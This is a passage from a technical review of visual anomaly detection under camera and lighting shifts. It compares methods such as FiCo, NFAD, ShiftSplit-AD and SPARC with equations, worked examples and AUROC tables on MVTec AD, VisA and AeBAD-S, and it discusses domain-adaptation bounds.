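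The FiCo method adds a small compensation module after each decoder block. The detector compares the encoder's features with $f_k + C_k(f_k)$, where $f_k$ is the output of block $k$ and $C_k$ is its module. Training on altered copies teaches the modules to supply the missing style. A separate filter, used only in training, pushes the earlier modules to agree with the last one, so that the decoder blocks themselves keep only what is normal in every style.

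The table gives AUROC on PACS after training on photographs. Chen and colleagues also ran GNL themselves.

| Test images | RD4AD (%) | GNL, published (%) | GNL, re-run (%) | FiCo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 81.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Art | 61.1 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Cartoons | 60.3 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
| Sketches | 55.1 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 62.3 |

GNL's gain on sketches shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.0 in the re-run. FiCo leads GNL by an average of 2.9 points using the re-run scores but 1.7 using the published ones, so its advantage is uncertain. The compensation modules alone raised the average by 0.4 points, and most of the improvement came after the filter was in place. This only weakly supports the idea that missing style was GNL's main problem.

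FiCo's advantage also disappeared on real engine blades. In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues measured 75.7% for FiCo on AeBAD-S, compared with 81.1% for RD4AD. FiCo also scored lower than RD4AD on the unshifted VisA images (88.9% compared with 96.3%), so its settings may not have suited these datasets. It may also have done worse because it learned style from software alterations, which don't reproduce a new camera angle.

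### Artificial anomalies in the same style

GNL and FiCo are trained without anomalies, so they get no direct signal about which differences matter. Mirzaei and colleagues train with artificial anomalies that share the style of the normal images but differ in content.

To make one, they use Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which parts of an image most influence a network's output. They compute one map for the original image and another for a mildly altered copy, then multiply the two, so a region scores highly only if it matters in both. They then pick a high-scoring window that covers 20–50% of the image, distort it with two harsh transformations, such as rotation or elastic warping, and leave the rest unchanged.

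The teacher, a frozen ResNet-18 with one trainable layer, learns to tell normal images from artificial anomalies. The student, a second network, learns to match the teacher's output on normal images and differ from it on artificial anomalies. The difference between their outputs is the anomaly score. Mildly altering both groups of images makes the networks less likely to use colour to tell the groups apart.

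In one test, the model is trained on real street scenes from Cityscapes and then tested on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* (GTA5). The researchers cut a square from the centre of each picture. A square showing only things such as roads, buildings and cars counts as normal, while one containing a pedestrian, a bicycle or a traffic sign counts as anomalous. The table compares the full method with simpler versions and with GNL.

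| Training method | Cityscapes, AUROC (%) | GTA5, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GNL | 81.6 | 67.1 |
| No artificial anomalies | 81.2 | 65.4 |
| Distort a random region | 85.7 | 81.7 |
| Distort the whole image | 91.9 | 81.0 |
| Distort the core region | 92.9 | 84.2 |

Most of the gain on GTA5 came with the artificial anomalies, regardless of which region was distorted. The version without them also uses a simpler loss, which may account for part of the gap. Distorting the core region instead of a random one added another 2.5 points. Warped buildings look nothing like pedestrians, so the artificial anomalies apparently don't have to resemble the real ones closely. However, the researchers' theoretical error bound grows with the distance between the two, and they warn that the method may struggle if real anomalies are very different. It may also struggle with textures, which have no clear core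 region.

The 84.2% result may have used target images. The main text describes training only on source-domain images, but an appendix describes adding normal images from the shifted domain, equal to 5% of the training set, for every dataset. In a separate experiment that did include this 5%, the method scored 79.8% on GTA5 and GNL scored 65.2%. The method therefore beats GNL by about 15 points or more whether or not the first test included target images.

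The method gives up some accuracy on small industrial defects. On unshifted MVTec AD, it scored 94.2%, compared with RD4AD's 98.5%, so RD4AD would be the better choice where the camera and lighting never change. With the altered backgrounds and borders, the method scored 87.6%, far above RD4AD's 56.8%.

### Removing nuisance directions

NFAD, the method of Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, estimates which feature directions respond to imaging conditions and then removes them from the residuals, instead of training the detector to ignore the domain. This requires real changes in lighting or background to move features in roughly the same directions as software alterations do. Defects overlap heavily with the removed directions, so they must also leave enough evidence in the remaining ones.

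The underlying detector uses a frozen DINOv3 and a second network that learns to reconstruct DINOv3's features from normal images with 40% of the patches hidden. MMR, from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, also reconstructs features from partly hidden images.

The directions to remove are the columns of $V$, the matrix behind the earlier measurement of how far defects and nuisance overlap, with 16 columns for lighting and 16 for background. If $z(x,p)$ is the feature vector of patch $p$ in a normal training image $x$, and $F$ is an alteration, such as multiplying the brightness by 1.40, the displacement is

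$$\Delta(x,F,p) = z(F(x),p) - z(x,p).$$

The object is the same in both terms, so the subtraction mostly cancels its contribution and leaves the effect of the alteration. For each of the two sets of alterations, the method averages the matrix $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over images, alterations and patches. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which patches move most. The method doesn't subtract the average displacement first. If brightening moved every patch by $(3, 0)$, subtracting the average would leave only zeros, but the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ would still identify the first axis.

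Subtracting the part of a residual that lies inside $V$ gives the corrected residual:

$$r' = r - VV^\top r.$$

NFAD computes $V$ separately for each of the four encoder layers it uses. To score a whole image, it removes all of $V$ and averages the highest 1% of values in the anomaly map.

Removing $V$ can erase part of the evidence at the defect itself, so locating a defect requires more care. For each direction, the researchers compare how much its average over an image varies between images with how much its value varies across all patches. This ratio is high for directions that respond to overall brightness and low for those that respond to small details. The map for locating defects keeps the quarter of directions with the lowest ratios. It also removes less of the other directions if an image's anomalies are already concentrated in a few patches.

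The correction raised AUROC on AeBAD-S from 86.7% to 91.0%. Over five training runs, the corrected detector averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. MMR, the next-best detector in the comparison, scored 84.6%, so NFAD had about a third of its lead over MMR before the correction.

The table shows the corrected detector's AUROC for each part of AeBAD-S, followed by the correction's effect on the residuals. The ratio compares the typical residual size in defective patches with that in normal ones.

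| Part of AeBAD-S | AUROC (%) | Squared length removed from normal residuals (%) | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 90.6 | 39.5 | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| New background | 95.6 | 52.2 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| New lighting | 91.7 | 43.8 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| New view | 86.0 | 39.4 | 1.91 | 1.84 |

The parts of the benchmark with new lighting and new backgrounds both score higher than the unshifted part, so shift isn't the benchmark's only difficulty. The part with new viewpoints is the hardest. None of the alterations imitates a change in viewpoint, and the correction removes no more from these images than from unshifted ones.

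The ratio of defective to normal residuals fell in three of the four parts, so the correction did not generally make defects stand out more from normal patches. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues think it instead makes scores more comparable between images, by removing drift that raises all of an image's residuals together. That would improve the ranking of images even if the average ratio stayed the same. However, the 91.0% is an average of each part's AUROC, so it doesn't show whether a single threshold would work across all four.

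On unshifted images, average AUROC was higher with the correction, rising from 98.3% to 99.0% on MVTec AD and from 98.2% to 98.9% on VisA. The gain on VisA is doubtful, because *NFAD* reports 98.8% both with and without the correction in another experiment.

Under severe corruption, the correction recovered only a small part of the loss. At contrast level 3 on VisA, it raised AUROC from 71.0% to 75.6%, about a sixth of the way back to the clean score. The gain at level 3 was 4.5 points for noise but 1.4 points for brightness, even though the alterations used to find $V$ included brightness and not noise. The size of the gain therefore does not depend only on how well the alterations match the expected shift.

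### Other encoders and detectors

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues repeated the AeBAD-S test with eight frozen encoders, keeping the settings fixed. AugReg and DeiT learned from labelled photographs, and BEiTv2 learned by predicting hidden patches.

| Encoder | AUROC without correction (%) | AUROC with correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 55.2 | 73.6 |
| DeiT | 57.8 | 67.6 |
| BEiTv2 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
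| DINOv2 | 63.0 | 83.1 |
| CLIP | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| DINO | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 85.1 | 91.2 |
| DINOv3 | 86.7 | 91.0 |

The correction helped every encoder, by 10 points on average. Weaker encoders tended to gain more, but DINO was an exception, gaining only 0.3 points. The researchers explain that its uncorrected score was already saturated on this benchmark, but DINOv2 with registers started 5 points higher and still gained 6.1.

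The correction helped less when the researchers added it to existing detectors. RD4AD gained at most 1.8 points and PatchCore at most 1.5. With 64 directions per set instead of 16, PatchCore fell below its uncorrected score, and UniAD dropped from 56.0% to 51.9%. The researchers attribute UniAD's failure to its design, which trains one model on many kinds of object. This explanation is unconvincing for AeBAD-S, which contains only engine blades. A more cautious conclusion is that anyone adding the correction to a new detector needs to test it first.

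### Splitting each image's residuals

NFAD requires alterations to be chosen before deployment, but *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) tests a method that needs no alterations. The method assumes that a domain shift affects many patches of an image in a similar way, while a defect affects only a few.

The method uses a small, frozen DINOv2 that divides an image into 256 patches. It subtracts the nearest normal feature from each patch and stacks the residuals as the rows of a matrix $R$. It then looks for two matrices, $L$ and $S$, that minimise

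$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert R - L - S\rVert_F^2 + 10\,\lVert L\rVert_* + 8\sum_{i=1}^{256}\lVert S_i\rVert .$$

The first term is half the sum of squared errors. The second is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which encourages $L$ to describe the residuals with a few shared directions. The third is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $S$, which encourages most rows to be zero. The method discards $L$ and uses the average length of the five longest rows of $S$ as the anomaly score.

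On AeBAD-S, this raised AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The gain was not uniform across the four types of defect:

| Defect type | All residuals, AUROC (%) | $S$ only, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| Fracture | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Groove | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Breakdown | 88.9 | 78.0 |

The method improved detection of the three types that the original score detected poorly, but did almost 11 points worse on the one type that the original score detected well.

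Muhamath also measured false alarms at a fixed threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure. He set the threshold to flag 5% of the clean images of undamaged bottles from MVTec AD, then added noise to those images. The original score flagged all of the noisy images, as in the worked example, where every normal target image exceeded the old threshold. The new score flagged 5%, the same rate as on clean images. But Muhamath chose the method's settings using bottle test images, so the result may be too favourable.

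The method made detection worse on four other MVTec AD categories, which were not used to choose its settings. It lowered average AUROC from 98.9% to 91.3% on clean images and from 98.8% to 89.3% on images with the same noise added. The noise that ruined the threshold for bottles barely affected the ranking in these categories, so the method had little to correct and removed useful evidence instead.

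The formula helps explain the loss. Suppose only $k$ patches differ from normal and they all have the same residual. The algorithm first subtracts up to 10 from the matrix's only non-zero singular value, which leaves each of these patches with a remainder of length at most $10/\sqrt{k}$. It then sets every remainder shorter than 8 to zero. For two or more patches, $10/\sqrt{k}$ is at most 7.1, so $S$ is zero and the defect disappears from the score, however large it is. Real residuals are less uniform, but $L$ absorbs defects that change several patches in the same way.

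Measurements on bottles agree with this. It took an average of 48 shared directions to describe 90% of the squared length of the residuals for undamaged bottles with noise, but only 43 for damaged ones, so the defects were at least as easy to summarise with a few directions as the noise was. On its own, the discarded matrix $L$ separated clean damaged bottles from sound ones with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 98.3% for $S$. The loss was larger for locating defects, where pixel AUROC fell from 98.2% to 89.6%.

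ShiftSplit-AD finds new directions in each test image, and a large defect can determine them. NFAD prevents this by fixing its directions in advance using normal images, but it still removes defect evidence. On AeBAD-S, it shrinks normal and defective residuals by similar proportions.

As a compromise, Muhamath also tried weighting the row lengths of $S$ by 0.75 and those of $L$ by 0.25. This recovered most of the loss on the four MVTec AD categories, reaching an AUROC of 97.4% on clean images, but it reduced the score on AeBAD-S from 72.9% to 70.8%. The best weight depends on how much of the residual comes from the shift, which can't be determined from source images. Muhamath suggests setting the weight with normal images collected for calibration.

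## Adaptation with a few normal target images

A few photographs taken under a new lamp can show how it shifts the features of a defect-free part, which source images can't. Someone has to check that the photographed parts have no defects, which is usually feasible for eight or ten images. The harder problem is that these few images have to represent everything that is normal in the new domain.

### A new product or a new domain

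"Few-shot" refers to two different tasks. In few-shot learning of a new product, the detector has only a few normal images of the product, and the test images are taken under the same conditions. In few-shot adaptation, the detector has plenty of normal source images, plus a few from a target domain where the conditions have changed.

AnomalyDINO (2025), designed for the first task, compares each patch's DINOv2 features with stored features from normal images. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (Zhai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoundAD for the same task. FoundAD adds an artificial defect to about half of the normal training images, then passes the original and resulting versions of every image through a frozen DINOv3. It trains a small network to turn the features of the resulting version into those of the original. At test time, the network repairs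 a new image's features in the same way, and the anomaly score is the squared distance between the features before and after the repair.

With one normal image per product, FoundAD's AUROC was 96.1% on MVTec AD and 92.6% on VisA, and with four it was 97.1% and 94.4%. PatchCore scored 83.4% and 79.9% with one image, even though it had a separate model for each product and FoundAD used one network for all products. A good encoder therefore needs very little data when the camera and lighting stay the same. These tests don't measure adaptation, because the reference and test images come from the same domain.

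### What the earlier methods align

*When Unsupervised Domain Adaptation meets One-class Anomaly Detection* (Mejri, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) compares five earlier methods for using target images: BiOST, TSA, ILDR, IRAD and MsRA. Not all of them were originally one-class detectors.

*Bidirectional One-Shot Unsupervised Domain Mapping* (BiOST; Cohen and Wolf, 2019) translates images between a domain with many images and a domain with only one. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, on the larger domain, then adapts a copy to the single image. To translate an image, it encodes the image with one autoencoder and decodes it with the other. To align the two sets of codes, BiOST trains the networks to preserve an image translated to the other domain and back, and to preserve a code from the larger domain passed through the copy's decoder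 and encoder. Losses on the single image never change the larger domain's autoencoder, so it can't overfit to that image. Later researchers used BiOST's reconstruction error on target images as an anomaly score.

TSA, by Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Semantic Augmentation for Domain Adaptation*, adapts a classifier by moving source features towards the target. For each class $c$, it computes the difference $\Delta\mu^c$ between the target and source means, and the covariance $\Sigma_t^c$ of the target features. It then adds a random vector to each source feature, drawn from

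$$\mathcal{N}(\lambda\,\Delta\mu^c,\ \lambda\,\Sigma_t^c).$$

If source bicycles average $(1, 2)$ and target bicycles average $(4, 2)$, then with $\lambda = 1$ the source bicycles move by about 3 along the first axis, with a random spread like that of the target bicycles. TSA has to predict the classes of the target images, so $\lambda$ starts near zero and grows as the predictions improve. TSA also needs labelled source classes because it trains with a classification loss. With only one class, the classifier always gives that class a probability of 1, so the loss is always zero and training has no effect. TSA therefore needs changes before it can work as a one-class detector.

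IRAD was designed for a one-class source and a few normal target images. Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation*, use a shared encoder $E_{\text{sh}}$ for both domains, a private encoder $E_{\text{pv}}$ for the source, and a generator $G$ that turns codes back into source images. For a source image $x_s$, a target image $x_t$ and a random vector $z$, the generator makes three images:

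$$G\big(E_{\text{pv}}(x_s) + E_{\text{sh}}(x_s)\big), \qquad G\big(E_{\text{pv}}(x_s) + E_{\text{sh}}(x_t)\big), \qquad G\big(z + E_{\text{sh}}(x_s)\big).$$

A fourth network is trained to distinguish these images from real source images, and the others are trained to make it fail. The second image looks like a source image only if the target's shared code contains what the two domains have in common. The third image is generated without the private code, which prevents the private encoder from storing all the information. Further losses push the shared codes of the two domains together and push each source image's shared and private codes apart. Finally, an Isolation Forest is trained on the shared codes of both domains. It splits the data at random and treats points that are isolated after few splits as anomalies.

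One of IRAD's losses requires the second image to match $x_s$ exactly, although $x_s$ and $x_t$ are not a pair. The model can satisfy this loss most easily by giving all normal images nearly the same shared code. That suits a one-class detector as long as anomalies get different codes, but training includes no anomalies to ensure this.

ILDR (Kumagai, Iwata and Fujiwara, 2019) infers a hidden representation of each domain. Mejri and colleagues place it in a different category from IRAD because it uses labelled anomalies as well as normal images from the source. MsRA (2023) aligns what its title calls "multi-spectral" representations of the two domains and needs only normal images.

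### How a few images can mislead

A single photograph of a face doesn't show which details belong to the domain and which belong to the person. Given one image of a person with glasses, none of the methods Cohen and Wolf tried could add glasses to other faces or remove them. They explain that the networks treated the glasses as part of the skin around the eyes.

More images help, but slowly. The features of $k$ images vary around their mean in at most $k-1$ directions, so ten images reveal at most nine directions of normal variation in a feature space that may have 768 dimensions. A detector that fits the ten images closely may flag a defect-free part that varies in any other direction. Mejri and colleagues cite this risk of overfitting as a reason to prefer large unlabelled target sets, but they rely on a survey of few-shot learning and don't measure it themselves.

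Yang and colleagues' digit experiments offer some direct evidence. They compared IRAD with an unadapted Isolation Forest, using MNIST as the source and 50 images of one digit from another collection as the target. The table shows AUROC averaged over the ten digits. USPS contains scanned handwriting, which looks much like MNIST, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Detector | USPS (%) | SVHN (%) |
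|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest, source and target images | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Isolation Forest, target images only | 86.3 | 51.9 |
| IRAD | 90.6 | 56.3 |

On USPS, adding the source images without aligning them lowered the forest's score by 31 points, so source data can make detection worse. Using the source images with IRAD was better than ignoring them, but only by about four points. On SVHN, where the domains differ most, even IRAD did little better than chance.

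IRAD's accuracy on USPS rose as the number of target images grew from 10 to 100. It also rose for about five passes through the training data and then fell. Yang and colleagues explain the fall with a theorem:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{JS}}\big(\mathcal{D}^{Y_S}, \mathcal{D}^{Y_T}\big)^2 .$$

The left side of the bound adds the errors on the source and the target, and $d_{\text{JS}}$ measures the distance between the two domains' label distributions. The paper argues that this distance is positive because "normal" means something different in each domain. But the labels are only "normal" and "anomalous", so the distance is zero if both domains have the same share of anomalies, however different the images look. The bound also stays the same throughout training, so it can't explain why the error starts to rise after the fifth pass. Overfitting to a small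 target set is a simpler explanation.

### SPARC, one cell at a time

SPARC, which Han and colleagues released in August 2026, corrects the patch features of a frozen encoder before an existing detector scores them. It trains no network and uses two to eight target images verified as normal. It handles each cell of the patch grid separately, because new lighting may affect the edge of a part differently from its interior.

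For one cell, let $f^{(1)}, \dots, f^{(k)}$ be the features of the $k$ calibration images. SPARC computes their mean,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} f^{(\ell)},$$

and subtracts it from each of them. The differences span what Han and colleagues call the disagreement subspace, the directions in which normal images from the new domain differ from one another. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions for this subspace, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. The corrected feature of a test image is

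$$f_{\text{corr}} = f - VV^\top (f - \mu).$$

The $k$ differences sum to zero, so they span at most $k-1$ directions. SPARC removes all of these directions, so it has no rank to tune. NFAD also removes directions from features, but it finds them by digitally altering source images.

For example, suppose two calibration images have the features $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,2,0)$ in some cell. Their mean is $(1,1,0)$, the differences from it are $(0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and $V$ contains only the second axis. A test feature of $(1,4,1)$ differs from the mean by $(0,3,1)$. SPARC removes the part along the second axis, $(0,3,0)$, and returns $(1,1,1)$. If the second coordinate records a reflection and the third records a scratch, SPARC has correctly removed the reflection and kept the scratch.

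The method cannot check that interpretation. If a defect moves a feature from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,5,0)$, SPARC moves it back to $(1,1,0)$ and erases the defect. Defective patches do overlap with the removed directions, far more than chance would predict. The share of their squared distance from the mean that lies in $V$ is 11.9% on MVTec AD 2, 6.4% on AeBAD-S and 19.5% on VisA, compared with less than 0.5% for random directions.

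SPARC also doesn't remove an offset that all the calibration images share. Suppose the new lamp adds 3 to the third coordinate of every target image. The calibration features become $(1,0,3)$ and $(1,2,3)$, and their mean becomes $(1,1,3)$. Their differences from the mean stay the same, so $V$ does too. SPARC then moves a sound test part from $(1,4,3)$ to $(1,1,3)$, which is still at distance 3 from a stored source feature of $(1,1,0)$. SPARC would therefore not correct the shift in the first worked example, where every target image had the same offset. It can improve the ranking of images whose offsets vary. Han and colleagues measure only rankings, so their results don't show how many sound parts an old threshold would reject.

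Detectors that store normal features need the same correction applied to those features. In the example, a source feature of $(1,3,0)$ would be at distance 2 from a corrected test feature of $(1,1,0)$ only because one was corrected and the other wasn't. SPARC therefore also corrects the saved training features and rebuilds the reference from them. On MVTec AD 2, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% when both the test features and the reference were corrected, but fell to 60.2% when only the reference was. Correcting only the test features gave 82.9% on MVTec AD 2, but lowered the score on VisA from 94.3% to 86.8%.

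When SPARC removes all $k-1$ directions, every calibration image moves to the mean. In the example, both $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,2,0)$ become $(1,1,0)$. The calibration images then look more typical than any new normal image will, so an operator needs additional normal images to set a threshold.

### Results with and without a shift

Han and colleagues drew eight calibration images at random from the normal test images of each category and scored the rest with and without SPARC. They did this five times. Two versions of AnomalyCLIP score whole images without using patch features, so SPARC can't change their AUROC. The table shows the change in AUROC for the other seven detectors, in percentage points. VisA and RAD have no deliberate shift.

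| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD-S | VisA | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSc | +33.1 | +8.2 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| PaDiM | +21.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| SPADE | +17.2 | +5.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 |
| WinCLIP | +16.4 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +14.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| PatchCore | +14.8 | +2.2 | −0.3 | +4.0 |
| AnomalyDINO | +10.3 | +1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The average gain across the eight products of MVTec AD 2 and the four parts of AeBAD-S was 13.8 points. AU-PRO rose by 3.5 points. Without a deliberate shift, most changes were small and some were negative.

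Gains differed greatly between the two shifted datasets, averaging 18.3 points on MVTec AD 2 but 4.8 on AeBAD-S. Much of the gain on AeBAD-S came from SubspaceAD, which improved by 36.5 points under new lighting, 14.1 with new backgrounds and 1.8 under unchanged conditions, as expected of a correction for domain shift. AnomalyDINO did not show this pattern, gaining 2.8 points under unchanged conditions, 2.1 under new lighting and 2.6 with new backgrounds, and losing 0.4 from new viewpoints. SPARC needs each cell to show the same part of the object in every image, but the blades in AeBAD-S are not aligned, which may explain some of the smaller gains.

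### The source of the gain

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with normal images from the training set to test whether the calibration images have to come from the target domain. For the six detectors in this control, AUROC changed by an average of −0.3 points with training images and +14.3 points with images from the deployment lot. The correction therefore needs target images to be useful.

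This control doesn't establish that SPARC learned the new lighting, because the two sets of calibration images also show different scenes. MVTec AD 2 contains photographs of each scene under several lights, so the same heap of walnuts can appear in both a calibration image and a test image. SPARC moves the calibration image exactly to the mean, and will move another photograph of the same heap close to it. All the calibration images are normal, so the overlap lowers the scores of normal test images in particular, which raises AUROC.

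To check whether the gains on MVTec AD 2 depended on the same scenes appearing in both the calibration and test images, Han and colleagues removed every photograph of a calibration scene from the test set. The average gain for the seven detectors fell from 18.3 points to 1.6. SubspaceAD still gained 5.4 points, SPADE 3.1 and PaDiM 2.0, but AnomalyDINO gained only 0.7 and WinCLIP lost 0.7. For locating defects, the average AU-PRO gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.6.

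Most of the headline gain on MVTec AD 2 therefore depends on having seen the same objects before, which is a form of overfitting. Han and colleagues regard the original protocol as the intended use, in which a few images from a lot calibrate the detector for the rest. But a production line usually photographs each part once, so uninspected parts are new scenes, and the 1.6-point gain is a better estimate of the benefit to an operator. There is no equivalent test for AeBAD-S.

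The remaining experiments use the original protocol, so their gains on MVTec AD 2 include the effect of repeated scenes.

### How many images, and how clean

On MVTec AD 2, the average gain was 4.2 points with two calibration images, 9.5 with four and 18.3 with eight. More images reveal more directions of harmless variation, but they also cover more of the test scenes, so the rise doesn't show how quickly SPARC learns a new domain. On AeBAD-S, the average gains were 1.7, 2.7 and 4.8 points, and PatchCore gained no more from eight images than from two.

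The researchers also tested what happens when someone mistakes defective parts for sound ones, by replacing some of the eight images with anomalies from the same category. A defective image adds the direction of its defect to $V$ in the cells the defect covers, so SPARC erases similar defects there. The average AUROC gain fell steadily:

| Defective images among the eight | Average AUROC gain (points) |
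|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 |

Defect localization worsened sooner. With three defective images, four of the seven detectors still gained at least a little AU-PRO, but the average change was already negative. Han and colleagues suggest that an operator with few defects might skip verification and use the first eight images of a lot. The AUROC results give this some support, but the test used artificial replacements rather than an unfiltered production stream.

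The effect of the correction also depends on the encoder. With PatchCore on MVTec AD 2, all eight encoders gained between 13.2 and 20.4 points. On AeBAD-S, DINOv2 gained 5.6 points, DINOv3 stayed at 76.6% and CLIP lost 0.8 points. CLIP also lost 6.0 points on VisA and 16.3 on RAD, so the correction can seriously reduce performance where there is no shift to correct.

### Rival uses of the same images

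A fair comparison must give every method the same eight images. The simplest baseline subtracts the calibration mean from each cell and leaves the directions unchanged. Averaged over eight detectors and all four datasets, this baseline lowered AUROC by 6.6 points, while SPARC raised it by 4.6 points. A version of SPARC with one subspace for the whole image raised AUROC by 0.8 points.

The mean-only test subtracts the same target mean from the test features and the stored source features, which leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged. PaDiM's average score also stayed the same. Removing a shared offset would require subtracting the source mean from the source features and the target mean from the target features, so the test doesn't rule out that approach.

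CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of two domains, comes closer to doing this, although it uses one mean for the whole image. It raised AUROC on the shifted datasets by 1.8 points for PatchCore, PaDiM and SPADE, but lowered AU-PRO by 2.8. However, the test hardly used the covariances, because Han and colleagues scaled the features to length one, which limits their total variance to 1, and then added 1 to the variance in every direction. The added variance hides almost all the differences between the domains except those in their means.

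Another competing method updates the encoder's normalisation statistics, the averages and variances it uses to rescale its internal features. The better version blends statistics from the eight target images with the original ones, which are weighted as if they came from 16 images. The table compares this version with SPARC for the same three detectors on the shifted datasets. The last column covers only MVTec AD 2.

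| Correction | AUROC | AU-PRO, 30% limit | AU-PRO, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended statistics | +1.5 | +4.0 | +6.1 |
| SPARC | +12.9 | +3.4 | +2.7 |

SPARC achieves a clearly higher AUROC than blending, but blending is better for locating defects, especially when few false alarms are acceptable. SPARC's AUROC lead shrinks once repeated scenes are taken into account. On MVTec AD 2, blending raised the three detectors' AUROC by an average of 2.0 points, and SPARC raised it by 1.9 on unseen scenes. These figures come from different test sets because blending wasn't tested on unseen scenes.

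An operator could also treat the new domain as a new product and start again. FastRef, a few-shot detector from 2026, uses the eight target images and none of the training set. Han and colleagues ran it with the same type of encoder as PatchCore.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2, AUROC (%) | AeBAD-S, AUROC (%) | VisA, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastRef, eight target images only | 83.7 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
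| PatchCore with SPARC, eight target images and the training set | 83.6 | 66.3 | 93.9 |

On VisA, where the conditions hadn't changed, PatchCore had the full training set and led by ten points. On the two shifted datasets, having the full training set gave it no advantage over starting again with eight images. SubspaceAD with SPARC did better than both, scoring 85.8% on MVTec AD 2 and 88.1% on AeBAD-S, but it also uses a much larger encoder, the biggest version of DINOv2.

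## Adaptation with an unlabelled target set

A camera on a production line can collect thousands of target images, far more than anyone will inspect. They cover much more of the normal variation than eight verified images do, but some of them will show unlabelled defects.

Unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses such images, has mostly been studied for classifiers. Only the source images have labels, and a network learns features whose distribution is the same in both domains. This approach can't be applied directly to a one-class detector, because its target set contains anomalies but its source set doesn't.

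### Why matching whole domains fails

The usual justification for matching the domains is an upper bound on the target error. Mejri and colleagues write it as

$$\epsilon^t \le \epsilon^s + d\big(f(\mathcal{D}^s), f(\mathcal{D}^t)\big) + \lambda .$$

Here $\epsilon^s$ and $\epsilon^t$ are the error rates on the source and the target, and $d$ measures how much the distribution of the features $f$ differs between the two domains. The constant $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single detector can achieve on both domains. Training can reduce the first two terms, but measuring $\lambda$ requires target labels, so most methods assume it is small.

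*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a simple example that aligning the domains can itself make $\lambda$ large. Source features are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and target features between 1 and 2, and every point between −0.5 and 1.5 belongs to class 1. A detector that predicts class 1 only in this interval makes no mistakes. Moving the source right by 1 and the target left by 1 makes both domains cover the range from 0 to 1, so $d$ is zero. But class 1 now occupies the upper half of the range in the source and the lower half in the target. A detector that classifies a point correctly in one domain misclassifies it in the other, so its error rates in the two domains always add up to 100%.

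One-class detection has a similar problem whenever the target set contains anomalies. Suppose 10% of target images are anomalous and the features of the two domains match perfectly. Any detector then flags the same share $q$ of images in each domain. Every flagged source image is a false alarm, so the source error is $q$. The target error is at least the difference between $q$ and 10%, so the two errors add up to at least 10%. A detector that accepts every image reaches this minimum, but it misses every anomaly.

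In principle, a detector could also reach the minimum by flagging exactly the target anomalies and 10% of the source images. But Deep SVDD trains the network to bring all source images close to one centre, and matching the domains then brings the anomalies there too. Mejri and colleagues call this problem the "two-fold unsupervised curse", because labels are missing for both the anomalies and the target domain.

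Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(\mathcal{D}^{Y}_S, \mathcal{D}^{Y}_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(\mathcal{D}^{Z}_S, \mathcal{D}^{Z}_T)\Big)^2 .$$

The first distance compares each label's share in the two domains, and the second compares their features. The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. The theorem that Yang and colleagues used to explain IRAD's results is the special case with perfectly matched features. For a source without anomalies and a target with 10%, that case gives a minimum of only 2.6%, well below the 10% from direct counting. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives the same 2.6% as a minimum for the target error alone when the source error is zero.

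The bound rises as the features become better matched, which is consistent with an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on three digit datasets with different proportions of each digit. They trained a classifier together with a second network whose task was to distinguish the domains. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

The reverse problem occurs when only the source contains anomalies. For machine faults, *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) shows that alignment alone would pull the features of source faults onto normal target data. In that setting, labelled faults can keep the two apart. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) warns that adaptation could make patients with a disease resemble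 healthy people, and provides valid p-values for anomalies flagged afterwards. These p-values limit false alarms, but they can't identify a patient whom the adapted detector no longer flags.

### Aligning only the largest cluster

Mejri and colleagues avoid aligning the whole target set by assuming that anomalies are rare. If normal images also resemble one another, the largest group of similar target images should be mostly normal, and the method aligns only that group with the source. It has four steps:

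1. A frozen CLIP encoder turns each target image into a feature vector.
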